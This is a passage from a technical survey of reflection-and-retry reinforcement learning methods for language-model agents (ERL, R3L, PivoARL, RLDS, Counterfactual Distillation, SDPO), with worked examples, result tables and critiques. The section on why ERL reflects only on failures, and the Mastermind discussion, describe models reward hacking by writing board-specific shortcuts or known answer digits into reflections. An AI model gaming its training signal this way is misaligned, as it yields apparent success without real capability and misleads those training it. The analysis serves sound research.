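Suppose the model plays the 3×3 Frozen Lake board from earlier four times, where C is a hole, B is the goal, and the agent starts in the top left corner. All four attempts fail. With GRPO alone, the model would learn nothing from this group. With ERL, it writes four reflections and plays four more games, two of which it wins. The retry rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If GRPO compares the reflections with each other and the retries with each other, the updates look like this (the reflections are invented):

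| Reflection | Retry reward | Advantage of first attempt | Advantage of reflection and retry | Internalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ends the game and B is the goal | 1 | 0 | +1 | yes |
| D is dangerous, so step on C | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| Go Right, Right, Down, Down | 1 | 0 | +1 | yes |
| B is the goal, so head for it | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |

The four failures have now led to eight non-zero advantages and two examples to imitate. Suppose both successful retries went Right, Right, Down, Down, and that without a reflection the model would play those moves only 2% of the time. Each example then contributes a loss of $-\log 0.02 \approx 3.9$, counting only the moves and not the reasoning. If training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7, and the model will often solve this board on its first try.

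The table also shows that credit assignment is imprecise. The last reflection is true and useful, but the agent happened to fall into the hole on the way, so training discourages the reflection along with the bad moves. The third contains no rule and would fail on most other boards, yet it receives the same reward as the first.

If all four retries fail too, every advantage is zero again and there is nothing to imitate. ERL therefore helps with very hard tasks only if reflections make success more likely. For a task that the model solves 1% of the time, ten ordinary attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success. Four attempts and four retries have an 8% chance if the reflections don't help, but a 61% chance if they raise the success rate of each retry to 20%.

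### Why the model reflects only on failures

In early experiments, the model also reflected on successful attempts. Training became unstable and the model generalised less well. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking. After a win, the model could write down a shortcut that was certain to work on the same board, like the list of moves in the example. The retry then succeeded and training reinforced the shortcut, even though it was useless on other boards.

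The paper also attributes the problem to the balance of the training data. Early in training, when most first attempts failed, reflections and retries outweighed ordinary attempts in the updates, even though they came from prompts that the deployed model will never see. With the gate, the model still learns from successful first attempts through ordinary reinforcement learning.

The gate deals better with the first of these problems. When most attempts fail, most also pass the gate, so reflections and retries still make up much of the early training data. The gate also doesn't rule out shortcuts altogether, because a model that has just failed can still see the whole board and may work out a route while reflecting. Trying each reflection on a different board would penalise reflections that contain such a route, but ERL always retries the same board.

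*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) makes a related objection in terms of description length, the amount of text needed to specify a behaviour. Before internalisation, a successful retry requires both the reflection and the attempt that follows from it. Afterwards, the attempt is enough because the weights have absorbed the reflection. This is compression, but each reflection deals with a single episode, and ERL has no step for finding patterns that many successful attempts share. The objection describes the algorithm fairly but understates what training can do. Training on every board updates the same weights, so a rule that helps on thousands of boards will be reinforced far more often than a route that works on only one.

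A lesson trained into the weights is also hard to undo. A reader pointed out on the paper's Hugging Face page that if the symbols in Frozen Lake changed meaning, the trained model would keep following the old rules. This is true of any training that changes only the weights, including GRPO, but it matters more for a method whose main successes come from learning the rules of a fixed game.

### The test tasks

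Shi and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on two grid games and a question-answering task. Each game had 10,000 training boards and 100 different test boards. Neither game's prompt explained the rules.

In Frozen Lake, one of the games, the generator places the start and goal at random and makes sure that a path connects them, but it doesn't check that the goal can be reached within the eight-move limit. By a simple count of distances, the goal is more than eight steps away on about 5% of boards, and holes make the route too long on some others. The best possible score is therefore probably around 0.95.

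The other was Sokoban, where the agent has to push a box onto a goal square. It can't pull the box, so a box in a corner can't be moved out. The grids measure 6×6 to 8×8 including the outer walls, and again use letters without explanation: A is the agent, B the box, C the goal, D the floor and E a wall. Every puzzle can be solved in at most eight moves, and the agent gets eight, so a single wasted move on the hardest puzzles means failure. After each move, the environment reports whether the agent moved, but the only reward is 1 for solving the puzzle.

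HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, such as which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. The model can search a copy of Wikipedia and has five turns to answer. An exact answer earns a reward of 1. A partly correct answer earns its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, if that score is at least 0.3. Anything lower earns 0. Unlike in the games, the prompt explains the search tool and there are no hidden rules to discover. Internalisation applies to any retry with a reward above 0, so here the model also learns to imitate retries that were only partly right.

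ERL got fewer first attempts per task than the baseline's ten, to equalise computation, but the paper gives two different figures. The main text gives half as many for each attempt, which would mean five first attempts and up to five retries, while the appendix gives four of each. Four makes more sense as an equal budget, because the reflections also take computation. At a success rate of 5%, four attempts all fail 81% of the time and ten all fail 60% of the time, so ERL relies heavily on its retries. The researchers stopped each training run by hand when it seemed to have converged, which leaves some room for judgement.

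### Results

The table gives the average reward on the test tasks, which is the success rate in the two games. The last two columns show versions of ERL with one component removed.

| Model and task | Reward-only | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
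| Olmo, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

ERL beat the baseline in all six comparisons, but the size of the gain varied widely. On Sokoban, Qwen went from 0.06 to 0.87, while Olmo, which has more parameters, reached only 0.20. On Frozen Lake, Olmo gained more, improving by 0.27, while Qwen had little room to improve and ended close to the best possible score.

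The Sokoban baseline is consistent with almost every group of ten attempts failing. A model that doesn't know it has to push a box onto C will rarely do so by accident within eight moves. The need to discover the rules seems to explain ERL's advantage better than Sokoban's demand for long-range planning and recovery from mistakes. Shi and colleagues cite both, but a limit of eight moves, on puzzles that may need all eight, leaves little room for long-range planning or recovery.

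Performance on HotpotQA improved by 0.11 for Qwen and 0.03 for Olmo. On this task, the model mostly repeats the same cycle of searching and answering, and partly correct answers earn rewards, so the baseline has more to learn from.

The table contains no error bars. With 100 test boards, the standard error is about 0.03 for a success rate near 0.9 and 0.05 for one near 0.5, if each board counts once. The large gains far exceed this noise, but Qwen's gain of 0.08 on Frozen Lake is borderline.

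ERL also reached high rewards in less time than the baseline. Throughout training, retries earned more than first attempts, which shows that the reflections continued to help, but also that the model never did quite as well without a reflection as with one. Some of that gap can't be closed, because a reflection may contain facts that are useful only for one particular board or question.

### How much the reflection contributes

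In the version without reflection, the model receives the complete record of its first attempt, including the feedback, and a general instruction to do better. It then retries, and training still internalises successful retries. On Sokoban, this raised Qwen's score from 0.06 to 0.59, about two thirds of ERL's gain, without any written diagnosis.

On Frozen Lake, however, the version without reflection scored 0.60 with Qwen, far below the 0.86 of reward-only training, so retrying with the record in view can hurt. One possible reason is that the record makes it easy to fix a single route without stating any rule, so the model imitates moves that suit one board. The smaller groups of first attempts may also have hurt, since reward-only training was already working on this game. Across all six comparisons, the version without reflection beat reward-only training four times, though by only 0.02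 on Olmo's Sokoban puzzles.

A retry can also succeed by luck, as *VRL-Bench* (2026) shows for agents whose weights stay fixed. When an agent retried questions without seeing any reflections, its success rate still rose from 36% to 50% over repeated trials. Reflections gave an early advantage that did not necessarily last as the agent got more tries. A useful extra control for ERL would be a retry with neither a reflection nor the earlier attempt in the prompt, to separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of another chance.

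None of the variants removes internalisation, so the table can't show how much of ERL's gain comes from imitating successful retries and how much from rewarding the reflections and retries with GRPO. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this question by training only on explanations, without training the actions directly.

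The evidence that memory helps is weak. Removing it made no difference to Qwen on HotpotQA or Sokoban, lowered its score by 0.08 on Frozen Lake, and slightly improved Olmo's Sokoban score, from 0.20 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects poorly may store a wrong rule early on and pass it to later reflections. This could well happen, but a difference of four puzzles in a hundred is too small to show it. If the experiments did follow the printed rule, under which the memory stays empty, then the versions with and without memory are the same algorithm, and the differences between their scores are only run-to-run variation.

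### An independent test with the opposite result

In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Kim, Jeon and colleagues adapted the released ERL code as a baseline for their method, ACE-RL, which trains a model to write notes that it keeps using. ERL scored below GRPO on all four of their benchmarks at equal training compute.

They used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on Mastermind, where the agent guesses a secret code of three to five digits, and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as Shi and colleagues on AppWorld and on MiniSWEBench, a set of real software bugs from GitHub. Each score is the expected best reward from three attempts, and the error is one standard error across the test tasks.

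| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | ERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind | 0.431 ± 0.014 | 0.686 ± 0.010 | 0.615 ± 0.010 |
| MiniSWEBench | 0.146 ± 0.029 | 0.245 ± 0.040 | 0.234 ± 0.038 |

ERL did improve the model on both benchmarks. On MiniSWEBench, its deficit of 0.011 is well within the error, so the two methods are tied. The gap of 0.071 on Mastermind is several times the error. But Kim and colleagues trained each method only once, and these errors don't include variation between training runs.

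Several differences could explain why ERL won in one paper and lost in the other. The most important may be what the agent can learn from a failed attempt. In Shi and colleagues' games, a good reflection contains hidden rules that apply to every board. Kim and colleagues' Mastermind prompt already includes the rules and strategy advice, so the agent mostly learns the secret code from a failed game, and that code is the same in the retry but different in every other game. ERL's general instruction to improve the prompt doesn't forbid writing known digits into it, whereas the prompts for ACE-RL do. A retry that starts with those digits will score well, and internalisation then trains the model to guess them from a prompt that contains no clue to the code. If this happened often, the model would learn to make random guesses with confidence.

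Partial rewards may have made internalisation worse. In the grid games, only a fully successful retry earns a reward, so the model imitates only successes. In Mastermind, the reward is the score of the best guess, and a guess with half its digits in the right places and the rest wrong earns 0.5. Kim and colleagues' version of ERL weights the imitation by the retry's reward, so the model would also imitate such a losing game, at half strength. On MiniSWEBench, a patch that doesn't fix the bug still earns 0.2 during training. AppWorld's reward is either 1 or 0, so partial rewards can't be the whole explanation.

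The GRPO baselines differed too. Kim and colleagues discarded groups of attempts that all failed or all succeeded, and generated twice as many attempts as needed so that enough useful groups remained. They did not filter ERL's groups this way. They also counted only the compute used to update the weights, not the compute used to generate text. ERL trains on its reflections and trains twice on successful retries, so it probably gets fewer updates from the same amount of compute. Shi and colleagues instead roughly matched the number of attempts and compared the methods by elapsed time.

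Model size is a less convincing explanation. A model with 0.6 billion parameters may reflect badly, as Bensal and colleagues found with others of about that size, but the 4-billion-parameter model that did so well on Sokoban also failed to beat GRPO on AppWorld and MiniSWEBench. Scoring the best of three attempts could also have affected the result, since it favours a model whose attempts vary, and imitation tends to make attempts more alike.

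In both papers, the researchers' own method performed best, and neither group had much reason to tune the competing methods carefully. The results are compatible if ERL is mainly good at discovering rules the model hasn't been told. For programming and other tasks with known rules, Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to prefer ERL to GRPO.

### Self-Review Reinforcement Learning

A smaller follow-up did find an advantage on a task with known rules. In *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation*, Amin and Yildirim (2026) applied nearly the same loop to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. They trained Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B with three first attempts and three retries per problem, and compared this with GRPO using six attempts per problem.

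Their gate is stricter than ERL's because the model reviews its work only if all three first attempts fail. These are exactly the groups from which GRPO would learn nothing. The printed formulas contain the same threshold error as ERL's and also apply it to distillation, which would then never happen, but the accompanying text makes clear that successful retries qualify for it.

With Qwen, both methods started at a reward of about 0.71 and stayed close for the first 50 of 219 training steps. After that, SRRL was consistently ahead on 473 validation problems, and it also finished ahead with Olmo. These results modestly support ERL's basic idea outside hidden-rule games. Qwen's starting score was lower than its published result on these problems, which Amin and Yildirim attribute to the strict answer format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to format answers correctly,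 and a wrong format is easy for a model to detect and correct in a review.

The later paper *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) adopts ERL's internalisation method, distilling successful retries, and combines it with a more structured report that identifies the step from which the retry should resume.

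## Retrying from the step that went wrong: R3L and related methods

ERL restarts every failed task from the beginning. In Frozen Lake this takes at most eight moves, but an agent that goes wrong at step 40 of a longer task has to repeat 39 steps before it can try anything new, and it may make a new mistake on the way. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of completing five steps without an error. A full restart also makes credit harder to assign. If two attempts differ in twenty places and only one succeeds, their scores don't show which difference mattered.

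*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restarts from the middle of an attempt rather than the beginning. Its retries begin at the pivot, the step the model identifies as the cause of the failure. The paper appeared in January, a month before ERL, and is by a different team, although the first two surnames are the same.

### How R3L works

For each task, the model makes four ordinary attempts and up to four retries, to match the eight attempts of the GRPO baseline. After each ordinary attempt, it fills in a report with five fields:

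- a summary of the attempt
- the root cause, found by repeatedly asking why
- a verdict of success, inefficient success or failure
- a suggestion for doing better
- the earliest step at which the root cause appeared, or 0 if the whole strategy was wrong

Unless the verdict is success, the training program rewinds the environment and the conversation to the step that went wrong, adds the report to the prompt and lets the model continue. It then joins the original opening to the new ending and deletes the report, just as ERL's internalisation step deletes the reflection. ERL's internalisation step uses only rewarded retries, but R3L puts all retries in the same group as the ordinary attempts, and the bad ones get negative advantages.

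Suppose an agent has ten steps to put a clean mug on the desk. In steps 1 to 5 it searches a cabinet, finds the mug on a shelf and carries it to the sink. At step 6 it leaves for the desk without washing the mug. It puts the mug down at step 7 and looks around until it runs out of steps. The report identifies step 6 as the mistake, so the retry starts at the sink with the mug still in hand. The agent washes the mug, walks to the desk and puts it down at step 8. The retry takes three new actions, while starting over would take eight.

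Say all four ordinary attempts fail and two of the four retries succeed. The mean of the eight scores is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives these advantages:

| Part of the attempt | GRPO's rule | R3L |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt, steps 1–5 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Failed attempt, steps 6–10 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Successful retry, steps 1–5 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Successful retry, steps 6–8 | +1.73 | +3 |

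The zeros come from a mask on the first five steps. Both attempts share those steps, so the steps can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded. They stay in the model's context but don't affect the update, so the update no longer discourages the agent from taking the mug to the sink.

The +3 comes from what the paper calls positive amplification. With $\alpha = 3$, the advantage of attempt $\tau$ becomes

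$$\hat{A}(\tau) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } R(\tau) = R_{\max} \\ \alpha A(\tau) & \text{if } A(\tau) > 0 \\ A(\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the best reward in the group. Shi and colleagues argue that when most attempts fail, the failures overpower the few successes, and the model unlearns wrong answers without learning right ones. But GRPO's advantages always add up to zero. In the example, two successes contribute +3.46 and six failures −3.46, so any factor above 1 already tips the balance towards the successes. The paper calculates that hard tasks may need a factor of up to 3.

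The printed formula also can't be quite right, because if all eight attempts fail, the best reward is 0 and every failure would get an advantage of +3. The appendix gives a different rule, in which an attempt with the full reward of 1 gets an advantage of 1 and $\alpha$ multiplies only the other positive advantages. This fixes the all-failed case, but $\alpha$ then does nothing when rewards are pass or fail, and in the mug example the successes' advantage would shrink from 1.73 to 1.

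The last component is a supervised loss that keeps the model good at reflecting. Whenever a retry scores higher than the original attempt, the model also trains on the report that led to the retry, and on the new ending with the report still in the prompt. R3L drops GRPO's clipping and its penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### R3L's results

The experiments used three Qwen models, and the table shows average rewards for two of them. Reflect-GRPO adds retries to GRPO's groups without the mask or the amplification. Critique-GRPO retries every attempt in full after a written critique and keeps only the best retry. Math500 is a set of 500 math problems.

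| Model and task | GRPO | Reflect-GRPO | Critique-GRPO | R3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 0.720 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 0.614 | 0.559 | 0.613 | 0.663 |
| 1.5 billion, ScienceWorld | 0.366 | 0.347 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| 1.5 billion, Math500 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.404 | 0.424 |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.757 |
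| 7 billion, ScienceWorld | 0.378 | 0.356 | 0.388 | 0.403 |
| 7 billion, Math500 | 0.572 | 0.532 | 0.522 | 0.658 |

R3L had the best or joint best score in 26 of 27 comparisons, including those with the third model, Qwen3-4B, and five more mathematics tests, but many of the margins are small. ALFWorld has 140 test tasks, so the 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 0.015 over GRPO amounts to two tasks. Results also seem to vary considerably between runs. The smallest model scored 0.385 on ScienceWorld in the main results and 0.482 in a comparison of group sizes that nominally used the same settings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO did slightly better than R3L on ALFWorld (0.521 against 0.495).

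R3L's large gain on ALFWorld was measured against a GRPO run whose updates spiked in size around step 190, after which the run made no further progress. R3L's stability is an advantage, but a steadier GRPO run would have narrowed the gap.

R3L's largest relative gain over GRPO, 52%, was on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the smallest model scored 0.474 with GRPO and 0.721 with R3L. In both cases the model had trained on a different set of problems, and GRPO had lowered its score from 0.665 before training. When the model trained on GSM8K itself, it scored 0.814 with GRPO and 0.867 with R3L. In mathematics, R3L also used more feedback than GRPO, which used only the score. No environment supplies an error message for these problems, so R3L's training program compared each attempt with the correct answer and wrote guidance on the type of error.

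By restarting midway, R3L needed 34% fewer turns per task than GRPO on ALFWorld with the smallest model and 28% fewer with Qwen3-4B. But writing reports and training on them takes up most of the time this saves. With the smallest model, generating attempts and updating the weights took about 476 seconds per training step, compared with 494 for GRPO.

### How much the pivot contributes

Shi and colleagues removed R3L's components from the smallest model's training:

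| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 |
| Without the mask | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.378 |
| Without amplification | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.373 |
| Without reflection, retries or the mask | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.371 |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 |

On ALFWorld, the version without reflection kept 84% of the gain over GRPO, so most of the improvement came from other changes to the algorithm. In a separate test, however, standard GRPO with amplification reached only 0.807, which would be 42% of the gain. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, reflection and retries account for most of a much smaller gain. The mask adds about 0.01 on every benchmark, which is too small a difference to confirm with one run each.

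ALFWorld scores ranged from 0.914 to 0.942 as $\alpha$ varied from 1 to 7, with no trend. This fits the appendix's rule, under which $\alpha$ can't affect ALFWorld scores. If that rule applies, the differences reflect ordinary variation between runs.

A midway restart helps most when errors come late. During training, the average pivot moved from about step 2 to beyond step 6 on ALFWorld and from 2 to 12 on ScienceWorld, as the models learned to handle the early steps. On WebShop it settled near step 1, where a retry is almost a full restart. Some failures have no single wrong step. In one ALFWorld task, the agent spent 25 steps walking between the same few places and never looked at the armchair that held the keychain. The model chose step 0 as the pivot and advised a systematic search, and the retry succeeded in eight steps.

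None of R3L's ablations compares a pivot retry with a full restart. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for PivoARL, a similar method trained on Qwen3-4B. With three tries per task, pivot retries reached 94.5% on ALFWorld and full restarts reached 86.7%. On the puzzle game Minesweeper, pivot retries reached 78.1% and full restarts 61.5%, while both were close to 100% on ScienceWorld. The pivot version also used over 40% less interaction. The full-restart scores are identical to those of MetaRL, a separate method in the same paper, so other differences between PivoARL and MetaRL may have contributed to the gaps.

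PivoARL also gives the shared opening part of the retry's reward, whereas R3L gives it no credit. The agent in the mug example would therefore learn that going to the sink was a good idea. This seems sensible when the model has found the right pivot, but if the pivot is too late, the opening includes the error and PivoARL rewards that too.

### Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks

Using a single pivot assumes that one thing went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (RLDS), which researchers at the freelancing company Upwork published in September 2026, lets the model name a pivot for each of several skills. It keeps R3L's report, mask and loss on the reflection text, adds ERL's internalisation of successful retries, and drops positive amplification and a special baseline for retries.

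For every environment, the designers list a handful of subtasks with fixed weights. The model grades each of its own attempts from 1 to 5 on every subtask, and these grades divide up the reward. If attempt $i$ earned $R_i$ and got grade $g_{i,k}$ on subtask $k$, that subtask's share is

$$r_{i,k} = R_i \, \frac{g_{i,k} - 1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j} - 1)}$$

Suppose two ScienceWorld attempts both score 0.4. In the first, the agent gathered the wrong items but reasoned well. In the second, it gathered the right items but misread the result. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage. If the first attempt is graded 2 for gathering and 4 for reasoning, its shares of the score are 0.1 and 0.3, and the second attempt's shares are 0.3 and 0.1. Each subtask's average is 0.2, so the second attempt gets +0.1 for gathering and −0.1 for reasoning. A bell-shaped curve then concentrates each advantage around the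 step the model named for that subtask. For the second attempt, the update encourages the steps where the agent gathered the items and discourages those where it misread the result.

The shares always add up to the reward, so the model can't increase its reward by grading itself generously. But an attempt that scores 0 has no reward to divide, so in Frozen Lake, where all failures score 0, the grades can't distinguish one failure from another, although the pivots still can.

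The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO using ten attempts per task (eight on one of the four tasks), and with RLDS using six attempts plus up to three retries.

| Task | Gain over GRPO | Time per training step, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 11.5 points (9.8 to 13.3) | 0.89 |
| Frozen Lake | 9.8 points (7.0 to 12.8) | 2.4 |
| HotpotQA | within noise | 2.3 |
| DeepResearch | within noise | 1.6 |

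DeepResearch tasks require long, cited reports based on web searches. The bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which cover the choice of test tasks but not differences between training runs. RLDS was faster on ScienceWorld because retries there took only about a fifth as long to generate as the original attempts. On Frozen Lake, GRPO could have trained for more than twice as many steps in the same time, and the paper makes no comparison at equal compute.

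These gains also combine the effect of retrying with that of splitting the reward. The Frozen Lake scores work out to roughly 0.84 for GRPO and 0.94 for RLDS. The same model gained a similar amount from ERL, which used no subtasks, on ERL's version of the game. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from retrying. Good subtasks are also hard to write. The researchers needed several tries per environment and recommend using stages of the task as subtasks, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. When the subtasks were general skills such as reasoning and tool use, the model tended to name the same pivot for all of them.

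### Counterfactual Distillation

*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) uses pivots instead to widen the range of tasks a model can solve at all. The method starts from a model already trained with GRPO. Every few steps, and whenever it fails, the model picks a step to return to and writes a short lesson. The program resets the environment, replays the original actions up to that step and lets the model choose again with the lesson in its prompt. The new branch can fail and branch again, up to a depth of three, so the attempts form a tree.

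Training then uses the decision at the branching point. If $h$ is the history up to that point, $q$ the task and $a'$ the revised action, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid h, q)\big]$$

As in R3L, the training prompt leaves out the lesson. In the mug example, the model would train on washing the mug at step 6 but not on the rest of the retry. A second loss trains the model on successful attempts to preserve what it already knows. The algorithm printed in the paper stores every revised action, including those on branches that later fail, so it relies more on the model's judgement than R3L does.

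The table gives success rates in percent for one attempt and for the best of 128 (pass@1 / pass@128). All results are for a 7-billion-parameter model, except those on CodeContests (programming contest problems), which are for a 72-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Counterfactual Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.1 / 5.2 | 67.5 / 85.4 | 66.5 / 89.2 |
| ALFWorld | 26.1 / 78.6 | 69.5 / 91.4 | 67.5 / 94.3 |
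| ScienceWorld | 7.0 / 47.3 | 27.2 / 57.3 | 27.9 / 62.0 |
| Sokoban | 6.9 / 43.8 | 58.2 / 68.0 | 64.6 / 78.4 |
| CodeContests | 10.0 / 33.9 | 20.5 / 37.0 | 17.1 / 47.9 |

Pass@128 rose on all five tasks, but pass@1 fell on three. The method's advantage changed with the number of samples in different ways across tasks. On WebShop, it was slightly behind GRPO with 8 samples (75.8% against 76.2%) but 3.8 points ahead with 128. On Sokoban, it was 12 points ahead with 8 samples and stopped improving after 64. It was also ahead at the largest sample counts plotted for ALFWorld (512) and CodeContests (1,024).

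Ge and colleagues present Counterfactual Distillation as a remedy for reinforcement learning that only sharpens existing abilities. Their figures support that description of GRPO only on CodeContests, where it added 3 points to pass@128. On WebShop, GRPO raised pass@128 from 5.2% to 85.4%. Another 100 steps raised it to 88.6%, almost level with Counterfactual Distillation, and raised pass@1 to 71.2%. On Sokoban, 150 extra steps brought pass@128 only to 75.2%, short of the 78.4% in the table.

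Alternating the two methods worked best. With five rounds of Counterfactual Distillation after every 50 steps of GRPO, the success rate on Sokoban reached 78.7% with one attempt and 81.2% with 128, compared with 70.7% and 75.2% for the extended GRPO run. In this version, the model also trains on the reflections whose branches succeeded.

The most informative ablation kept the lesson in the training prompt. With the same revised actions, pass@128 dropped from 89.2% to 84.8% on WebShop and from 78.4% to 72.0% on Sokoban. Removing the lesson therefore helps carry the improvement over to ordinary attempts. Rehearsing successes without the revised actions gave 59.3% on ScienceWorld, compared with 62.0% for both together, a difference of only four tasks out of 150.

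### Environments that can't be rewound

All of these methods need to return the environment to a state partway through the task. This is easy for a mathematics problem, where the state is just the text so far, and for most games. Replaying earlier actions works only if they lead to the same state each time, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical in environments with a lot of randomness or hidden state. An agent can't unsend an email, and a live website may have changed by the second visit. Training on such tasks requires a simulator that can save its state. ERL is less demanding because it only has to restart the task.

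Even a perfect rewind can leave the agent with outdated beliefs. In the mug example, a note that the mug is on the desk becomes false once the agent is back at the sink. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents with frozen weights. Its system saves the environment and the conversation before each action, and its memory treats anything that depended on undone actions as history to check again. R3L has no such safeguard, and its retry prompt contains the whole report, including the summary of the abandoned attempt.

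### Blaming the wrong step

Shi and colleagues measured how often their models found the right pivot. In ScienceWorld, they derived the reference answers automatically from the environment's scores for partial progress. For each of the other environments, they labelled 100 failed attempts using human judgement and a DeepSeek model. The table shows the percentage of the model's choices that fell within one step of the reference, and the percentage of retries that succeeded late in training.

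| Model and task | Right pivot, training step 100 | Right pivot, training step 400 | Retry success, right pivot | Retry success, wrong pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 43 | 63 | 81 | 37 |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 57 | 76 | 85 | 43 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 45 | 60 | 51 | 14 |
| 1.5 billion, ScienceWorld | 36 | 61 | 76 | 29 |

Even after 400 training steps, the models blamed the wrong step in a quarter to two fifths of failures. The paper concludes that finding the right pivot causes retries to succeed. It probably helps, but simple mistakes are also easier to spot and fix. Retrying the same failures from deliberately wrong steps would separate the two effects. The ScienceWorld row is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that only 13.5% of that model's retries throughout training improved on the original attempt.

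Accuracy was much lower in other tests. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, asked to judge a whole failed attempt at once, identified the faulty step only 2% to 4% of the time on a benchmark called AgentErrata. A more structured procedure raised this to about 30%. R3L's models had the advantage of training in the environments where they were tested, and their answers still counted as correct if they were off by one step.

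Mistakes in identifying the faulty step may also be biased toward later steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps inherit an earlier error and can show stronger signs of failure, so they get blamed instead of the original mistake. In the mug example, putting a dirty mug on the desk at step 7 looks worse than walking away from the sink at step 6.

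In R3L, picking a step that is too late does more damage than picking one that is too early. If the model picks step 3, the retry repeats some good steps. The update wrongly discourages those steps in the failed attempt, but a successful retry that repeats them also encourages them. If the model picks step 7, the mask covers the real error. The agent may still succeed by carrying the mug back to the sink, but it then learns to recover from the mistake without learning to avoid it.

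## Scoring the first attempt in hindsight: Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

R3L depends on the model identifying the step that went wrong, and the model often picks the wrong one. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026 and presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, doesn't require this diagnosis. The model rereads its first attempt with the feedback in its prompt, and the change in each token's probability becomes the training signal. The model doesn't write a reflection or make a second attempt.

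### How SDPO works

Suppose a task asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order. The model stores the items in a `set`, which loses the order, and the program fails a test. The environment returns the input, the program's output and the expected output. SDPO puts this message in the prompt, places the original attempt after it, and has the model recompute its next-token probabilities at every position without generating new text. Because the test result now comes before the attempt, the model can use it when it reaches `set` and give more probability to `dict`, which keeps the order. Hübotter and colleagues show a real case in which an 8-billion-parameter model shifted probability from `set` to `dict` without having seen a correct solution.

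The advantage of a possible next token $v$ is the logarithm of the self-teacher's probability divided by the student's:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid f, x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the attempt up to that point. With invented probabilities, the position where the model wrote `set` might look like this:

| Next token | Student, without feedback | Self-teacher, with feedback | Advantage |
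|---|---|---|---|
| `dict` | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| `set` | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.15 |

GRPO would give every token of this attempt the same negative advantage, including the correct lines before the mistake. SDPO's advantages are close to zero at most positions, because the feedback doesn't change the model's assessment there. SDPO also raises the probability of `dict`, a word that doesn't appear in the attempt, so the model can learn from a failed program what to write instead.

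The loss is the on-policy form of context distillation, with the feedback as the extra text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \text{stopgrad}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid f, x, y_{<t}))\big)$$

Its gradient has the same form as a reward-only update that uses the advantages above, so an existing GRPO program needs few changes. To save memory, the implementation compares only the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together. The method adds one more pass over the attempt, which usually takes far less time than generating a retry.

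The feedback can include the environment's output and, if another attempt in the same group succeeded, that attempt as a sample solution. SDPO can therefore also train on tasks that return only a pass or a fail. But if every attempt fails and there is no error message, the self-teacher has no extra information and the group provides no learning signal, as in GRPO.

### A teacher that changes slowly

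Training could shrink the gap between student and teacher by changing either one. If it changed the teacher to match the student, the model would learn to ignore the feedback. The stop-gradient in the loss prevents this by treating the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update.

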